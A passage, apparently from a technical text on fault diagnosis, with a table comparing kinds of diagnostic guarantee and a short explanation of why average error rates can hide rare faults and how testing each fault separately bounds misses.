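|---|---|---|---|
| certainty within a bound | none after the delay bound | none | a model that includes every possible run |
| bounded error probability | limited on average, with a stated confidence | limited on average, with a stated confidence | independent samples from the conditions of use |
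| bounded false-alarm rate | no limit | at most α on average | healthy readings that stay like the calibration data |
| measured accuracy alone | known only for the test data | known only for the test data | test data that resemble actual use |

The theorem on recurrent networks fits none of these rows, because it limits neither missed faults nor false alarms.

Only the first guarantee covers each fault individually. A diagnoser with an average error of 0.1 per cent could miss every occurrence of a fault that appears in 0.1 per cent of samples, and the rarest faults are often the most dangerous. Engineers can address this by testing each important fault separately. If a diagnoser detects all of 300 independent, deliberately caused jams, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of jams under the same conditions.
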